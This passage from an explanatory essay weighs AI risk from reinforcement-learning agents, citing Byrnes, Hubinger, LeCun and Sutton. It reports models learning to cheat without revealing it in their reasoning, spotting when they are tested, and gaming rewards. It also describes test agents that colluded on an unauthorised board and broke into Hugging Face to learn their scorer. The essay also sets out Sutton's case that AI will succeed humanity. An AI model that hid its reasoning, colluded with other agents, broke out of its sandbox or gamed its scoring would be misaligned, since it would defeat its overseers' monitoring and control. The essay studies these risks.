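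An agent without pretraining could learn about people without becoming like them. In an example from the same post, a man called Ahmed queues for ice cream. An agent that watches him learns what he wants and that queueing gets it for him in a few minutes. Most human onlookers would also learn something about whether queueing there is socially acceptable, because people care about fitting in. The agent doesn't acquire the wish to fit in, and will queue only if it already has a use for ice cream. Understanding other minds doesn't supply that wish either, since hunters and soldiers often understand very well what their targets are thinking without wanting to fit in with them.

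LeCun's planner would be in much the same position. Video can teach its world model how people move and react, but the planner's cost functions would determine how it treats them. The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect either design to be kind by default. It is less conclusive about how badly such agents would behave, since that depends on reward and cost functions that nobody has written yet.

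Byrnes doesn't think staying with language models would avoid the danger. If they keep relying on imitation, he expects that they will never get far beyond human knowledge and that developers will eventually find another design that does. If language models do get that far, he thinks it will be because they are trained on what works. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented language, science and industry without any training data from outside. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning and would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. Their errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right to them, but selecting ideas by whether they worked would make the influence of pretraining fade.

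If a model were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens from people and then learned from another 15 trillion of its own every year, only a tenth of its data would be from people after nine years. As with AlphaProof, the share of data is a poor measure of influence, so this doesn't show how much of the human prior would survive.

Levoso, one of the first critics to comment on the post, replied that a model might also imitate the way people invent things. Levoso argued that people often pursue results without being sociopaths, so a model that learned to do it their way might invent things and stay decent. Levoso also suggested that competent adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent almost anything if they took good enough notes. Many of today's agents work in roughly this way. Byrnes answered that linear algebra has dozens of interlocking concepts, which nobody could learn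 from scratch within an hour, so people with such short memories would never get far enough to add to them.

Another commenter expected developers to keep training a model's character for as long as it learns. The model would interpret new experience through the values it already had, as people do, and the commenter thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs". Byrnes asked where the training data for this learning would come from. He thought the training would need some measure of success, and that the model would end up optimizing for that measure.

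Critics also point to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced mostly people who care about others, perhaps because sociopaths get caught too often and make poor allies. Developers could put AIs under similar pressure by having other AIs judge them, and they can inspect an AI far more closely than people can inspect one another. Byrnes replies that evolution worked on the reward function itself, over an enormous number of lifetimes. Programmers write an agent's reward function by hand, and they can't afford the millions of large training runs a comparable search would take. He also thinks a capable agent could easily keep up a pretence, much as people switch between discussing a television plot and discussing the actors.

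Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if an agent that learned by reinforcement alone, starting from random weights, did not turn out ruthless. Silver's company intends to build an agent without pretraining, so it may run the first serious test of his view. Good behaviour in a demonstration wouldn't show that he was wrong, because he predicts that too. Researchers would need to see what the agent did when it had something to gain and no sign that anyone was watching.

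### Reasoning that people can't read

Evidence is mixed on whether developers can learn a language model's intentions from its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the reasoning of another as it learned to program. The monitor caught far more cheating than it did from the other model's actions alone. But when the researchers trained the programming model against the monitor, it learned to cheat without writing about it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

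The two results may be compatible. A model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning, but an elaborate way of cheating on a programming test may take several steps that it has to write down. If so, written reasoning is most informative about misbehaviour that is difficult to carry out, and becomes less informative as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025, adapting an internal Anthropic document. He observed that the misaligned models researchers had found so far stated their bad intentions in their reasoning. He regarded these as the easy cases and expected later models to hide their intentions better. He thought that if reasoning kept revealing everything important about a model's goals, this would be an accident of training, and he would prefer to train models to report their intentions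 honestly.

Reinforcement learning could remove this source of information even if the model never tries to deceive anyone. A reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to keep reasoning in English. Byrnes cites a remark by Karpathy that reinforcement learning has been done properly when models stop thinking in English. The agents Silver and Sutton propose would be free to reason without words from the start.

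LeCun's planner would provide a different kind of record, because engineers could log every plan it considered and the predicted cost of each. They could see, for example, that it rejected a ramp because of the high cost of falling. But its predicted states are lists of numbers, and someone has to train another network to translate them. If that network were good at positions and poor at orientations, as with the cube in LeWorldModel, an inspector would know where the robot planned to put a knife but not which way the blade would point.

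Researchers are also trying to read networks' internal states directly. This field, called interpretability, could work on any of these designs. Hubinger argues that a more capable model gets better at acting well under observation, but not obviously better at keeping its thoughts from showing in its internal states. Byrnes is less hopeful about what developers would do with the findings. He expects that if they found an agent scheming and trained it again in the same way, they would get another schemer. If they instead trained it until their tools no longer detected scheming, they might only teach it to hide its thoughts.

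### Safety tests that go out of date

Developers usually test a language model before release, and its weights do not change afterwards. An agent that learns in use changes slightly every day. If each day's learning had a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous habit, the chance of at least one appearing within a year would be 31 per cent. Even with a perfect test every 30 days, a dangerous habit would go undetected for an average of 15 days.

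Separate copies for separate users would make the problem worse. If one copy in 10,000 became dangerous, a developer who tested 1,000 copies at random would miss all the dangerous ones nine times in ten. Learning from each moment only once, as Sutton prefers, would also make failures harder to investigate, because the agent discards the experience that changed it. A developer could store that experience separately for inspectors, but would lose some of the savings that make streaming attractive.

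The difference from today's models is smaller than it looks. An agent that keeps notes can behave differently after six months even if its weights haven't changed, and a test that starts without those notes won't detect this. Hubinger reports signs that language models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so even a test of fixed weights may show only how a model behaves in tests.

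Some ways of learning during use are easier to check than others. A developer could collect experience for a month, update one shared model, test it, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. Cursor's regular retraining of its autocomplete model comes close to this. A safety regulator would probably prefer this approach because it gives up the immediate, personal learning that Sutton's partner Javed wants.

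Silver and Sutton rely on users' complaints to correct the agent. This could work for faults that users notice, such as bad advice about sleep, but it can't address a skill that the agent has acquired and not yet had occasion to use.

### How quickly the successors might arrive

People would have less time to correct mistakes if capability rose quickly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes forecasts a sudden rise that needs only a modest amount of computation. He expects researchers to discover the learning method that brains use, which he places in the same broad family as MuZero. Systems built on it might look unimpressive until shortly before they overtook people.

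Silver and Sutton suggest that the need for real experience may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself, because that experience takes time to gather. Even if an agent designs a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors still have to give it to patients and wait for the results.

The brake is much weaker in simulation. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time gives an agent a year of practice in under nine hours, and thousands of copies can practise at once. Silver's company plans to train its agents in simulations, so the brake he describes would apply mainly to whatever the simulations get wrong. AI research is also mostly computer work. LeWorldModel trains on one chip in a few hours, so an automated researcher could test several variations a day without needing a robot or a patient. The brake would therefore slow medicine and materials science more than the design of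 better agents.

Existing systems only partly support the idea that modest computation is enough. DreamerV3 needed only one chip but had to learn each environment separately, and AlphaProof needed thousands of chips for mathematics alone. A human brain does far more on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't require a data centre to run. Training it may still take a great deal of computation, and Silver's investors evidently expect it to be expensive.

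A slow rise would give people more warnings, but Byrnes (2026) doubts that warnings alone would help. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* points out that researchers have watched agents exploit their reward functions for decades. In one case, an evolutionary program produced a player for a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It won by requesting squares so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed. Byrnes classes patching such tricks one at a time as control, meaning that an agent lacks the means to do harm, rather than alignment, meaning that it has no wish to. Researchers have not found a general method for alignment despite decades of such examples.

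### Whether the law would apply

Several laws identify the most capable AI by the amount of computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text.

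An agent that outputs only motor commands would not meet the second half of that rule, however much computation it had used. In *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, De Agostini (2026) quotes LeCun describing his company's work as AI for the physical world that "doesn't concern language". The Commission includes a model trained only to play chess or video games among its examples of models outside the rules, and that description would fit much of MuZero's family.

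Such an agent wouldn't automatically be exempt. Under the guidelines, a model that doesn't fit the rule of thumb can still be covered in exceptional cases if it can perform a wide range of tasks well, a test closer to the Act's own definition. The Commission would have to show this for each model, perhaps over the developer's objections. It wouldn't have this difficulty with Silver and Sutton's health assistant or Spanish tutor, since both would have to talk to their users.

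A separate problem is that the computation thresholds would miss the systems that worry Byrnes most if he is right that a superhuman agent could need only modest computation. DreamerV3's 8.9 days on one A100 chip come to at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about a four-hundredth of the lower threshold. AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days. At an assumed 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the lower threshold and well below the higher one.

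An agent that never stops learning also has no final total of training operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would pass 10²³ after a little over three years of use. A developer could release it as an exempt model and later find that it was no longer exempt. If a million copies were learning separately, regulators would have to decide whether to add their totals together.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, can cover a model whether or not it uses language. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later reinforcement learning, if they were trained on a broad data set and designed for general use. Lawyers could argue about whether an agent's own experience is a broad data set. Other rules depend on what a system is for, so a surgical robot would have to meet European safety standards whatever method controlled it. Those standards are meant to protect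 patients and do little to address the risk that an agent might resist its developer.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were language models, so they had the human prior and written reasoning that a successor might lack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, not stealing the answers.

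LeCun gave a simpler explanation in his interview with Forlini, saying the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He called such incidents "totally preventable". Forlini notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible, and that an OpenAI safety researcher had said AI laboratories' poor understanding of security was a main reason AI may cause great harm.

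The two accounts agree on much of what happened. Better sandboxes would probably have stopped this attack, and METR's reading doesn't suggest that the agents wanted power for its own sake. But OpenAI had only asked them to complete a test. If they broke into another company's systems to learn how the scorer worked, they were pursuing the score by means their developers hadn't intended, as the tic-tac-toe player did. LeCun's remedy is a form of control, and it becomes harder to rely on as agents get better at finding security flaws.

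The incident supports the view that language models trained with reinforcement learning already show the problem. Byrnes himself gives a reason to expect this in *Foom & Doom 2*. Suppose that of every 100 things a pretrained model might do, 55 are nice and stay nice, 5 are nice until there is something to gain from betrayal, and 40 are rude or incoherent. Preference training removes the 40 but can't separate the other two kinds, so their shares rise in proportion, to about 92 and 8. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds at the task, which may include betrayal. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. A successor without pretraining would not even start with the 55 behaviours that are nice and stay nice.

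At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 per cent from pretraining alone, 10 to 15 per cent from reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character already present in the pretrained model, and 20 to 25 per cent from long training on goals in the real world. By late 2025 he had cut the figure for pretraining to between 1 and 5 per cent and thought most current models were "pretty well aligned". He remained most worried about training on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, because an agent learns from them that money, influence and staying in operation are useful. He said at the time that developers had done too little of this training to have seriously encountered the problem.

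The July agents were working on a hacking test, not running a company, so the incident doesn't confirm his main fear. But it does show that a human prior and written reasoning are not enough to stop a large group of agents from doing something seriously harmful. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning was to blame. In July 2026 Byrnes still argued, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, that imitation accounted for most of what language models could do. One commenter there was less reassured than Byrnes by the anchor that pretraining is supposed to provide.

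### LeCun and Byrnes on where the danger lies

LeCun and Byrnes both doubt that language models will reach superintelligence, but they draw opposite conclusions about catastrophic risk. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks the warnings by Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have frightened the public and are destructive for everyone. According to De Agostini, he worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out.

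That worry is reasonable whatever one thinks about extinction. Rules written around the largest language models could burden LeCun's competitors or his own company without making a successor any safer. His explanation for other people's fears, that many safety researchers suffer from paranoia and belong to a "super toxic" movement called effective altruism, doesn't affect whether their argument is right. To have no concern at all, he must also be confident that the premise about goals doesn't hold for his own planner, and that confidence would rest on a cost module that nobody has tested.

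Byrnes has the opposite problem. He explains clearly why a new method might be worse, but the agents he describes don't exist yet. A commenter on his February post objected that he was reasoning from his own definition of a hypothetical machine. Small agents have gamed their rewards for decades, which supports his argument up to a point. But those agents knew nothing about people, so they couldn't show whether an agent that understood people well would treat them with indifference.

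Another critic raised a possibility between the two positions. A planner judges outcomes using concepts it has learned, which might include promise-keeping or caution. To work in the real world, it would also have to avoid plans that seem to succeed only because its model is wrong. The methods that prevent such mistakes might also help keep its learned concepts reliable. Safety would then be partly a by-product of capability, as LeCun hopes. However, an agent can understand accurately what a promise is and still give no weight to keeping one.

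### Sutton's case for succession

Sutton accepts more of the argument for catastrophic risk than LeCun does, but he doesn't regard its conclusion as a catastrophe. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AI would inevitably succeed humanity, for four reasons: no authority speaks for all of humanity or decides how the world should be run; researchers will figure out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time.

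Two of these claims amount to the premise about capability, and the last is close to the premise about power. The lack of a common authority is also one reason correction might fail, since no one could make every developer stop. Sutton nevertheless suggested that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in the AIs' achievements.

Succession need not mean extinction, because people might lose control of the world and still live well in it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes reports that Sutton says he doesn't hope for human extinction. Byrnes thinks Sutton is mistaken but doesn't consider him murderous. He also credits Silver, who has taken a more conventional position, with saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

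The comparison with offspring works less well for agents trained only on reward. Children inherit the drives that lead people to love their parents and friends, but an agent has no such drives unless someone builds them in. Byrnes rejects the idea that building them in would violate the agent's freedom. Evolution fixed everyone's drives, and he doesn't feel like his genome's puppet. An agent also has no natural reward function for its makers to leave alone, so even a developer who wants the agent to be free has to write one.
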